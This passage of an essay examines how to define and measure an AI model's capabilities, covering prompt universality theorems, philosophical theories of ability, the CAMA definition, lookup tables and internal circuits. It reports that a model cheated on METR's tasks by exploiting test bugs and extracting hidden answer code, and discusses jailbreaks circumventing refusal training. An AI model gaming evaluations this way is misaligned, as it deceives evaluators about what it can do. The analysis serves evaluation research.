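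He argues that text could replace soft prompts if several tokens spelled out each soft one, but the prompts would then be even longer, and the model would need weights that can read the spelling. He also grants that his theorem assumes a "highly specific" model that is unlikely to come out of training on real data. Hsu and Lai similarly object that earlier theorems generally need very particular weights, which nobody has shown that training finds. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a universality theorem for soft prompts, but it also identifies fixed transformers that no amount of prompt tuning can teach certain tasks.

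Petrov began his research hoping to prove that prompts have a fundamental limit, and he did find one that applies to any given attention head. Suppose that, without a prefix, a head gives 60% of its attention to one word of the user's text and 40% to another. A prefix that takes up half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%. The ratio between them stays the same, so the prefix cannot make the head favour the second word. It can only reduce both shares and mix something of its own into the head's output.

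In experiments, prefixes could bring out and combine skills a model had learned in training, but they failed to teach it some entirely new tasks. Changing as many weights as the prefix had parameters did teach it those tasks. This limit does not affect the universality theorem, because the theorem only requires the words of the question to attend to the prefix, not to one another in a new way.

We therefore still don't know how much a well-chosen prompt could make a real model do. The loose reading fails either way, because it gives the wrong answer for random networks and for the hand-built one, and a definition of capability should not depend on trained networks being harder to steer. A trained network can also produce an answer simply because the prompt contains it.

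### Restrictions on the prompt

The natural response is to still require some input to produce the behaviour, but restrict which inputs count. One restriction is to require the same prompt for every query, so that in an addition test only the two numbers change. Otherwise, whoever writes the prompts could add the numbers and tell the model to output 57 for one pair and 58 for the next. Under this restriction, the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" gives the right answer for only 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers.

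But a fixed text can contain a table of all the sums, in which case the model only has to look up the answer. The universality theorems also hold under this restriction, because the programs of Qiu and colleagues and the soft prompts of Hsu and Lai don't change with the question.

Requiring reliability across queries rules out lucky guesses and "output 57". It does not rule out the table, which gives the right sum every time, or the transformer that runs programs, which makes no mistakes under its idealised assumptions. Reliability is a property of the model and the prompt together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

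A strict enough limit on length excludes the table. But the limit has to be on information, because limiting the number of tokens restricts soft prompts very little. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that, in a transformer with a specially designed component, a fixed number of soft tokens is enough to approximate a continuous function to any precision. This works because each soft token consists of real numbers, and a real number can store unlimited information in its digits.

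A strict limit on length also excludes some prompts that evaluators may want to allow. Petrov describes research on Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. Tanzer and colleagues gave parts of the book to large commercial models, which came close to human performance at translating it. Aycock and colleagues later found that the models relied on the translated example sentences and got little from the grammatical explanations. These models presumably cannot translate Kalamang with a limit of 20 tokens but can with room for a book, though the book supplies much of what they need. Some people would call this an ability to translate Kalamang and others an ability to learn from examples, and the results fit both descriptions.

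The remaining option is to limit the search, and count a model as able to do only what someone could get it to do with reasonable effort. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Hsu and Lai note that finding a good text prompt is difficult because it is a discrete optimisation problem. A soft prompt can change by small amounts, so a search can follow gradual improvements, whereas a word is either in a text prompt or not. None of the theorems gives a method for finding the right text prompt for a real model.

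This limit is useful for judging what attackers could get out of a model this year. It is an odd account of what the model itself can do, because a better search algorithm would give every existing model new capabilities. The limit also fails to exclude the random transformers. Hsu and Lai find their prompts by solving linear equations, which is quick, rather than by searching. But they need correct values of the function, which someone else has to provide.

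A small search can put only a little information into a prompt. Suppose an evaluator generates a million prompts without using the answers, tests them all against an answer key and keeps the best. Choosing one prompt from a million adds about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. This is enough to make a model look somewhat better than it is, but far too little to supply a table of sums.

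### How much a short prompt can hold

Counting bits seems to be a way to settle whether a skill comes from the prompt or the network. The sum of two two-digit numbers is between 20 and 198, so there are 179 possible answers, and storing one takes $\log_2 179$, or about 7.5 bits. Storing all 8,100 sums separately, without compression, takes about 60,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits, so a 20-token prompt carries at most about 332 bits. The uncompressed table of sums would need more than 3,600 tokens, even if each token carried the maximum.

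If a model gets every sum right with one 20-token prompt, the prompt did not contain a table of the answers. That makes it plausible, but not certain, that the skill was in the weights.

That does not follow, because one instruction of about 20 tokens covers all 8,100 sums: "Add the units, carry the ten if there is one, then add the tens." A model that follows it still has to supply some knowledge, such as the meaning of "carry" and the sums of single digits, but the prompt supplies the method for combining them. The division is more extreme in the transformer of Qiu and colleagues, where the program spells out the whole method of addition and the weights supply only the means to run it.

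There are $179^{8100}$ ways to fill in the table, or about $10^{18248}$, and 20-token prompts can select at most $10^{100}$ of them. Any given model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible tables from such prompts, and its weights determine which ones. The addition table might be among them because the weights contain a procedure for adding, which the word "add" triggers, or because the model can follow instructions in general and the prompt contains suitable ones.

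For arbitrary facts, the count is much more informative. Suppose a model correctly recites a string of 1,000 random digits after a 20-token prompt. The string contains about 3,320 bits, and no short rule generates it. The prompt can have supplied at most 332 of those bits, and the chance of guessing the rest is negligible, so at least 2,900 or so must have come from the weights. The same reasoning applies to a telephone directory, or to anything else that has no description shorter than itself. It does not apply to addition, which has a very short description.

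Where the count doesn't help, an evaluator could run further tests. One is to take the method out of the prompt and leave only "23 + 34 =". If the model still gets the sums right, it did not need the instructions. Another is to replace addition with an invented operation of similar difficulty, explained in as many words. A model that handles the invented operation just as well is probably good at following instructions. If it adds perfectly but gets the invented operation wrong, it more likely has a procedure for adding in its weights. All these tests compare outputs on different inputs, so they need nothing beyond the input-output function.

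Step 3 therefore needs more than "some circumstances". A useful notion of capability has to specify how much the input may contribute to the output, and the right amount depends on why someone is asking. A regulator worried about poisons will not mind that a model can repeat a recipe its user has typed in, because the user already has it. But the regulator should be very concerned if a vague request from someone with no training in chemistry is enough to get a recipe. For addition, a reasonable claim might be that the model gets at least 99 per cent of two-digit sums right with one prompt of at most 20 tokens that contains neither the sums nor a method for working them out.

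## Ability as what the model would do if it tried

Limits on the prompt address answers that somebody else supplied, but not the opposite case, in which a model fails at a task it could have done. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to refuse harmful requests that it was capable of fulfilling, so a test that counted each refusal as a failure would have underestimated its abilities. Similarly, a good swimmer can swim even while she is lying on the beach, and philosophers have long tried to explain what makes that true.

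### Trying, opportunity and obstacles

The best-known account of ability is the *conditional analysis*, on which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as a power to act or not "according to the determinations of the will". The analysis fits most everyday cases. For example, a swimmer would swim if she tried, but would not lift a car however hard she tried.

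The conditional analysis does not fit a good golfer who misses an easy putt. He tried and failed, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he tried, yet he can sink putts like that one. One response is to distinguish a *specific ability*, which someone has when she is in a position to act here and now, from a *general ability*, which she keeps even when she has no opportunity to use it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and has to watch a child drown. Ben has the general ability to swim but not the specific one. The golfer also has the general ability to sink easy putts, and the conditional analysis may be right only about specific abilities.

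The philosopher Romy Jaster instead proposes a "success view", on which a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. One missed putt then makes little difference to whether the golfer has the ability. This proportion is much like a success rate, except that it excludes situations in which she doesn't intend to act.

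Conditional definitions also face counterexamples involving objects. A glass packed with styrofoam is still fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, so "fragile" does not simply mean "would break if struck". Philosophers call the packing a *mask*, because it stops the fragility from showing without removing it. The "new dispositionalists" conclude that the problem is with simple conditionals, not with the idea that ability depends on trying. They define an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, so an ability, like fragility, can remain when a mask stops it from showing.

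Randolph Clarke objects that this leaves out an ordinary sense of "can". If something beyond my control would stop me whenever I tried to act, I might well be unable to act, whatever dispositions I had. Both sides seem right about Ben, who still has the skill that the new dispositionalists describe but cannot use it to help the child.

### The red sweets

Keith Lehrer published the most famous objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. Suppose someone offers a woman red sweets, but she has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind her of drops of blood. If she tried to take one, she would succeed, because nothing is wrong with her arm. But she cannot bring herself to try, so she lacks the ability to take one even though the conditional is true of her.

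Mandelkern and colleagues replied in 2017 with a more careful conditional. On their account, a person can do something if some action is "practically available" to her and she would do it if she tried that action. An action is typically available if she could reasonably decide to do it. A woman whose phobia stops her from considering taking a red sweet does not meet this condition, so the account correctly implies that she cannot take one.

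Kittle thinks the example still works with a small change. People can have phobias without knowing it, so the woman might weigh up the options, decide on a sweet, and only then find that she cannot reach for it. Taking a sweet was practically available to her as Mandelkern and colleagues define it, so their account wrongly implies that she could take one.

He also has a more general objection. These theories treat trying to do something as simply acting with that aim, so "Can she try?" is the same kind of question as "Can she act?". If a theory explains what it is to be able to try, that explanation is already a theory of ability, and the conditional is unnecessary. If it doesn't, examples like Lehrer's still count against it. Moving from conditionals to dispositions may not help much, since Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that some of the old problems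 also affect the new dispositional theories.

### Refusal in the weights

Calling a model's refusals a mask is clearly right only when the obstacle is outside the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a product with a content filter that blocks every harmful reply before the user sees it. The model and filter together cannot give anyone a harmful reply, but the model itself keeps its general ability and lacks only what they call a "deployment-specific" one. Switching off the filter would leave the model's weights unchanged.

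Refusal training changes the weights, so it is more like toughening a pane of glass with heat than packing it in padding. A toughened pane survives blows to its face that would shatter ordinary glass, and we would say that the treatment made it less fragile, not that it hid the fragility. But the pane may still shatter if it is knocked on its edge, so whether it is still fragile depends on which blows we mean.

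Many models trained to refuse harmful requests will decline a plain request for hate speech but comply when the request comes inside a jailbreak. The same input-output function gives refusals for some inputs and hate speech for others. We can call the refusal a mask if we mean only that a plain request is a poor way to elicit what the model can do. None of this requires a separate ability behind the refusal.

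Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that refusal training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. The training changes the weights very little compared with earlier training, and its usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. A little further training undoes it, and the right prompts get around it. Only the last reason is directly about the refusal-trained model. The first two show that this model is close to its predecessor, but it could still have lost one narrow skill, and the third is about the model that further training produces, which has different weights.

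So if a jailbreak works, the fixed model still has the ability. If no input produced hate speech, the input-output function would contain no masked ability to produce it. Harding and Sharadin agree that we would then want to say the training had removed the ability, although their own definition does not easily support that conclusion.

### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Their definition starts from the orthodox analysis, which asks only for reliable success under some background conditions. They want an account of capability to meet three requirements:

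- *Reliability.* The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability.
- *Competence against performance.* The account should separate having an ability from showing it, so that the ability can stay the same while results vary with the method of elicitation.
- *Non-coincidence.* The account should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of an ability, and should provide a way to identify them.

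The orthodox analysis meets the first two requirements, but it does not rule out coincidental success. Kevin, the vase expert in the paper's example, might correctly sort every vase in the test into genuine and forged because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he sorts by wear and the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. In both cases he would be reliable without being able to detect forgeries.

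Language models can score well on a test without relying much on the ability it is meant to measure. McCoy and colleagues studied how BERT, an early language model, judged whether one statement follows from others. Its high scores came largely from three simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples designed to defeat these rules. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its right answers gave little evidence about whether it could reason causally.

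To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. On their *conditional analysis of model abilities*, or CAMA, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the model's output is "best explained by its being directed at" the task, then the model succeeds at it. The definition assumes that the evaluator has already decided what counts as a query and as success.

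They call this condition "trying" for convenience and say the choice of word does not matter. They take no position on whether a language model is an agent. "Trying" here describes an output and the best explanation of it, so it requires no prior decision or effort of will. It is a much less demanding notion than the one in Lehrer's example.

They propose a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at a task if

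1. the model gives a different output when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and
2. it gives the same output when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter.

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24 but stay at 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", because only the first change matters to addition. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first condition, and one picking random numbers between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a model can try to add and get the sum wrong.

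The full protocol for an evaluation has five steps:

1. Decide how to test the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Check whether each output is an attempt at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it does not.

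The evaluator can also ask about a particular deployment by restricting the queries and conditions to those that will occur there. If an auction house sold only vases that Kevin had memorised, he would have the ability he needed to work there, even though he could not detect forgeries in general.

### Two ways to get 19 per cent

CAMA divides a success rate into two parts. Let $t(c)$ be the share of outputs under condition $c$ that are attempts, and let $r(c)$ be the share of those attempts that succeed. Then

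$$\text{rate of non-accidental success} = t(c) \times r(c)$$

Imagine two models that each answer 19 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, with no lucky guesses. The first refuses 80 per cent of the questions and gets 95 per cent of the rest right. The second attempts 95 per cent of the questions and gets 20 per cent of those right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give them the same score. According to CAMA, the first model probably has the ability and the second probably does not, at least under these conditions.

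This separates capability from propensity differently than taking a maximum and an average does. Capability depends on $r$, and $t$ is the propensity to try. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting $t$ when people care how often a model will do something in practice. Both numbers can come from the same runs under the same conditions.

The division also distinguishes kinds of elicitation. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by making clear which task the model should attempt, which raises $t$. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises $r$, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Researchers who study jailbreaks already use something like $t$. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model makes "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful request, even if its instructions for making a bomb would not work. This is a sensible measure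 of whether an attack gets past the refusals, but not of how dangerous the instructions are.

On this account, Harding and Sharadin would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best. Kittle describes Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only with classical music. If we test both in the same room, at least one of them will fail. Giving every model the same prompt, as Liang and colleagues deliberately did in HELM, a large set of benchmarks, may seem fairest, but it can put some models at a similar disadvantage. To exclude prompts that simply give the answer away, Harding and Sharadin rely on the test of whether the model is trying.

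### How much the test for trying can do

This test relies only on the model's outputs for given inputs. To decide whether "57" was an attempt at addition, the evaluator looks at what the model outputs for 24 + 34 and for the reworded question, and these are further values of the same function. CAMA therefore makes step 3 of the argument more exact by treating a capability as a fact about a pattern of outputs across neighbouring inputs, many of which nobody would otherwise have tried. This pattern gives the function structure, but it is not something the network has in addition to the function.

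Harding and Sharadin grant that the test cannot separate two capabilities that lead to the same outputs under all conditions. For example, no change of input would distinguish "really understanding" a language from being sensitive to which words occur together if both gave the same outputs everywhere. They also allow that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model. In that case the definition would depend on more than the input-output function, even though the test does not.

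The evaluator has to choose the right changes to the prompt. A model that looks up its answers in a table of sums in the prompt will change its answer when 23 becomes 24 but not when only the wording changes, so the test will wrongly count it as trying to add. The evaluator can detect the lookup by putting a wrong sum in the table and checking whether the model repeats it. But the same method would also count against a model that follows a correct recipe for addition in the prompt, since altering the recipe would change its answers too.

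The test can also discard genuine failures. A model might add six-digit numbers correctly 60 per cent of the time, however the question is worded, and otherwise get a digit wrong, with the error changing when the wording does. Those wrong answers fail the second condition, so step 4 discards them. Only correct answers remain, so the model counts as reliably succeeding when it tries, even though it gets 40 per cent of the sums wrong.

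This is a fault in the test, not the definition, because a sum with one wrong digit is best explained as a failed attempt to add. An evaluator could count answers close to the correct sum as attempts. Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one way to apply the definition and warn that the test is too coarse for some tasks. In translation, for example, any change to the input may matter.

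### A model that never tries

A more serious problem is that, if the "if" in CAMA is read as in ordinary logic, CAMA gives every ability to two programs that have almost none. The first program answers every request with "I can't help with that." It never tries to write a sonnet, so the statement "if it tries to write a sonnet, it succeeds" is true because no case could make it false. The same holds for proving theorems and designing bridges. The second program is UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random, so practically none of its outputs would pass the test for trying.

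With people, we avoid this problem by imagining a situation in which they do try. The woman with the phobia is not trying to take a sweet, but we can ask what would happen if her aversion lifted for a moment. A fixed network's possible situations are its inputs, and its input-output function already covers all of them. If no input leads the model to try, then it could try only if its weights were different. Harding and Sharadin say they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case.

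Their protocol includes a caution that partly deals with this. The reliability of the success rate in step 5 depends on how many outputs the evaluator discarded in step 4, and they advise against confident claims when a model tries on only a very narrow range of queries. In those cases they suggest also looking at the model's internal states. This is good advice about evidence. An evaluator with no attempts left should conclude nothing, and step 5 ought to allow for that outcome. But the caution does not change the definition, so it leaves open whether a model that never tries has the ability. It also would not apply to the bad adder, because 60 per cent is not a narrow range.

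They also mention a repair, similar to Mandelkern and colleagues' reply to Lehrer, that would require the attempt to be practically available. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that it produces some text that counts as the action. Kittle's charge of circularity is much weaker here, because we can compute this probability without first knowing what the model is able to do. The program that always refuses has zero probability of producing a sonnet, so under the repaired definition it is unable to write one.

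We must also choose how probable an attempt has to be. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a real language model that samples freely always has some chance of beginning an attempt. Suppose we require the model to attempt at least 90 per cent of queries under some condition, and to succeed in at least 95 per cent of those attempts. It must then succeed non-accidentally on at least 85.5 per cent of queries under that condition. This is the orthodox analysis with accidental successes excluded. It improves on the original and gives the right answer for a model that refuses perfectly, but excluding those successes is now the only role that "trying" has in the analysis.

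An evaluator can also begin the attempt for a language model, which nobody can do for the woman with the phobia. Since the start of a reply is part of the next input, anyone with the weights can write the first sentence of a helpful answer and let the network continue. If it continues competently, we have found an input that brings out the ability. If it breaks off and refuses, we have learned only that this opening did not work.

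### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators have to decide how to treat non-attempts even if they have never heard of CAMA. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mainly on how the evaluators treated cheating.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It collects software tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and then sees which ones the model completes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol faced more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and an entire day. METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

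$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as $t$ increases. A model has an even chance at tasks where $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 11 hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, it does not mean the model runs for 11 hours.

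Estimates for strong models were already uncertain. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find a model's upper limit only if some tasks are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set contains few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guessed than measured.

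Sol added a different difficulty. METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

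| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

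Discarding the cheating runs closely resembles step 4 of CAMA. A model that copies a hidden answer is trying to pass the test rather than solve the task, so its success is no evidence that it can write the software. But METR identifies these runs by the method the model used, and the perturbation test might miss them. If someone changed the task, the hidden answer and the copied output would change too, and if someone only reworded it, the output would stay much the same. To catch the copying, an evaluator would have to put a wrong answer in the hidden code and see whether the model submitted it.

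Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solving 6 honestly, failing 6 honestly and cheating on 8. Its success rate is 30 per cent (6 in 20) if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (6 in 12) if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70 per cent (14 in 20) if cheating counts as success. As an estimate of how the model would have done without cheating, 30 per cent is right only if it would have failed all 8 of those runs, 50 per cent only if it would have solved half of them, as it did with the others, and 70 per cent only if it would have solved them all.

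That assumption is doubtful, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding the cheating would then also discard many tasks that the model would have failed, making the estimate too high. The estimate could be too low if the model took shortcuts on tasks it could easily have solved. Discarding Sol's cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is a practical case of the empty conditional, because those tasks had no honest attempts from which to judge what Sol would do if it tried. Harding and Sharadin's caution applies here, and the width of METR's interval quantifies it.

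CAMA requires success under some set of conditions, which need not be the first set the evaluator chose. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore look for instructions under which Sol cheats less, or repair the bugs it exploited, and run the same tasks again. This would provide the missing attempts, so nobody would need to guess their results.

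The highest figure is still meaningful, because finding a way to read hidden source code is itself a skill, and it may be the important one for someone worried about computer security. If the task is "get the grader to accept this by any means", the cheating runs were successful attempts. The same runs can therefore be evidence of one capability but not of another. They are also evidence of a propensity to cheat, which METR lists among Sol's undesirable propensities.

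METR has since changed the tasks it uses. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest results. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, which should help with the shortage of very long tasks. The update also adds more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task like that has no hidden answer for a model to extract, but people must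 judge whether an attempt succeeded.

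## Networks that behave alike and differ inside

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs for every input. If everything a model does is a value of its input-output function, these models do not differ in what they do. But a network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, on the way to its scores, and two networks can reach the same scores through very different activations. If one of them could have a capability that the other lacked, a model's input-output function would not determine what it can do.

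### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

The machine's programmers start from every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. The programmers record on tape those in which one party always replies sensibly. They might choose these by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the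 machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) reports Copeland and Proudfoot's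 answer that Turing never offered a definition. In their view, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, and a lookup table too big to exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

A network's behaviour can rule out a lookup table if the table would be too large for the network to store. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits. There are $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, or more than 600 million pairs for every bit. If such a network correctly adds a few hundred pairs picked at random, it cannot be looking up a separate entry for each pair. It must have some method that covers many pairs, though its outputs don't show which method.

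A lookup table's size matters much less if the question is what a capability is. For every language model with a limited context window, there is a lookup table that computes the same function. In principle, someone could build it by running the network on every possible input and recording the scores. McDermott similarly argues against Block that a programmer could turn an intelligent program into a table by applying mechanical rules, without anyone thinking up the replies. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and it is no longer obvious that it would lack the program's intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

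Block grants that his machine has the *capacity* to reply sensibly, so we can assess its capabilities without settling the dispute about intelligence. A capability claim can be about the result a system produces or the method it uses. A printed table of sums can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers, but it can't add them column by column. The input-output function determines only whether claims about results are true. Most of the capabilities that safety evaluators test for concern results, since instructions for making a poison are just as dangerous if they come from a table.

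### What grounds a disposition

Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition such as brittleness is anything more than the conditionals that are true of it. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that it isn't. In Block's summary, Ryle thought brittleness was merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. The opposing view is that a disposition includes the structure that makes the conditionals true, such as the bonds between the atoms in a pane of glass. On that view, two panes that broke under exactly the same blows could still have different dispositions.

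Ryle's view fits the argument that a fixed network has no capabilities beyond its input-output function. Each conditional of the form "given this input, the network would produce these scores" gives one value of that function, and on this argument a complete list of them would fully describe the network's capabilities. On the opposing view, a full description must also include the weights and activations that make the conditionals true.

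Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as a system trained to have many input-output dispositions at once. The same weights produce all of them, and the right response to one region of inputs may not indicate the right response to another. He contrasts this with computation that applies a common principle to inputs whatever their content. Two networks could give the same answer to every sum even if one had learned many separate responses and the other applied a rule. Both would get the same sums right, but the conditionals linking their inputs to their outputs would be true for different reasons.

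Block also distinguishes dispositions from capacities, which matters more for capability. To a first approximation, he specifies a disposition by conditionals of the form "if input $i$ occurs, the system produces output $o$". The conditionals for a capacity also include internal states, as in "if the system is in state $s$ and $i$ occurs, it produces $o$". A paralysed person therefore has the capacity to answer a question, because she would answer if her muscles worked. Similarly, Block allows that a machine may have a capacity that it can exercise only if its fuses are intact. In a fixed network, no input can change the weights, so conditionals about different weights don't describe anything the network will ever do, though they may still be true of it.

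### The chess engine multiplied by zero

A thought experiment makes the disagreement sharper. Take a language model that plays chess badly. For each input $x$ it computes a list of scores $z(x)$, one for every token. Now add a second part to the network, a strong chess engine made of artificial neurons. Whenever $x$ contains a chess position, this part finds the best move and produces a list $c(x)$, with 20 for the token that names the move and 0 for all the others. (Suppose that each move is a single token.) The enlarged network multiplies this list by a weight $g$ and adds it to the original scores:

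$$z'(x) = z(x) + g \, c(x)$$

If $g = 0$, the enlarged network gives the same scores as the original for every input. The engine still finds the best move each time someone types in a position, but no prompt can make that move affect the output. If an engineer changes $g$ to 1, the odds of the best move against any other token rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the model plays very well.

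On the functional view, a capability depends only on the input-output function, so the model with $g = 0$ is no better at chess than the original. The *internal computations conceptualisation* instead identifies a capability with a circuit (a group of connected parts inside the network) that performs the task, whether or not the network uses the result. On this view, the enlarged network has a capability that the original lacks, even though the two networks produce the same outputs.

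The best argument for the internal view is that the edit is too small to have supplied the skill. If the network stores $g$ as a 16-bit number, the new value carries at most 16 bits of information. Nobody can write a strong chess engine in 16 bits, so the skill must have been in the network before the edit. Block's definition of capacity supports the same conclusion, because the original zero value of $g$ works much like a blown fuse. An engineer who found such an engine in a model would also have little reason to report that the model had no chess ability.

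A defender of the functional view can reply that the circuit can play chess but the model cannot, just as nobody can drive a car that has a good engine but no gearbox. To show that the circuit performs the task, the engineer has to compare $c(x)$ with the best moves, so the internal view also relies on an input-output function, that of part of the network. That view also needs a rule to distinguish edits that reveal a skill from edits that add one. If engineers may change any number of weights, an untrained network has every capability that any choice of weights would give it. Unrestricted prompts raise the same difficulty, and limiting how much information the edit may contain helps for the same reason.

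Proponents of the internal view can accept that limit, since the chess edit easily meets it. But then the two sides mostly disagree about what the word "capability" should mean. The enlarged network contains a working chess engine, which matters to anyone who can edit the weights, but an opponent at the keyboard couldn't get a good game out of it.

Some definitions based on a network's internals exclude circuits that the network doesn't use. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, define competence by how a network responds when researchers change its internal representations. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. A competent model should switch to "crosses" if a researcher changes its representation of the subject from plural to singular, but not if the researcher changes something irrelevant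 to the verb.

To make such a change, Davies and colleagues train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. They alter the activations as little as they can to change the probe's output, then let the network finish its computation. The competence score is the average similarity between the resulting predictions and those that follow from a correct causal model of the task. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 14 tasks about relations between words, such as "a laser is a device".

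The chess engine whose output is multiplied by zero would add nothing to this score, because changing its activations would not change any of the network's outputs. Two networks with the same input-output function could still get different scores if they used different internal properties to produce their answers, so competence in this sense depends on more than that function.

### Image generators that could draw blue circles early

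Training could leave a network with skills that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for such skills in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on small synthetic pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which they had left out of the training data. The models took their instructions as numbers for colour and size, not as words.

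At various points in training, Park and colleagues tried to get small blue circles in three ways:

- They gave the ordinary instruction.
- They changed the model's internal representation by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue".
- They exaggerated the colour in the instruction, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue. They call this "overprompting".

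With ordinary instructions, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, but others did not. Changing the models internally worked consistently across the runs from about 6,000 steps. None of the methods worked before the models had learned to vary colour and size separately, which suggests that the internal change did not produce the circles by itself.

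Park and colleagues conclude that a model can have a capability before ordinary prompts reveal it. Their experiment shows this, but the result is compatible with the functional view. Overprompting, which only exaggerates the colour in the input, worked as early as the internal change did, so at 6,000 steps the network already produced small blue circles for some inputs.

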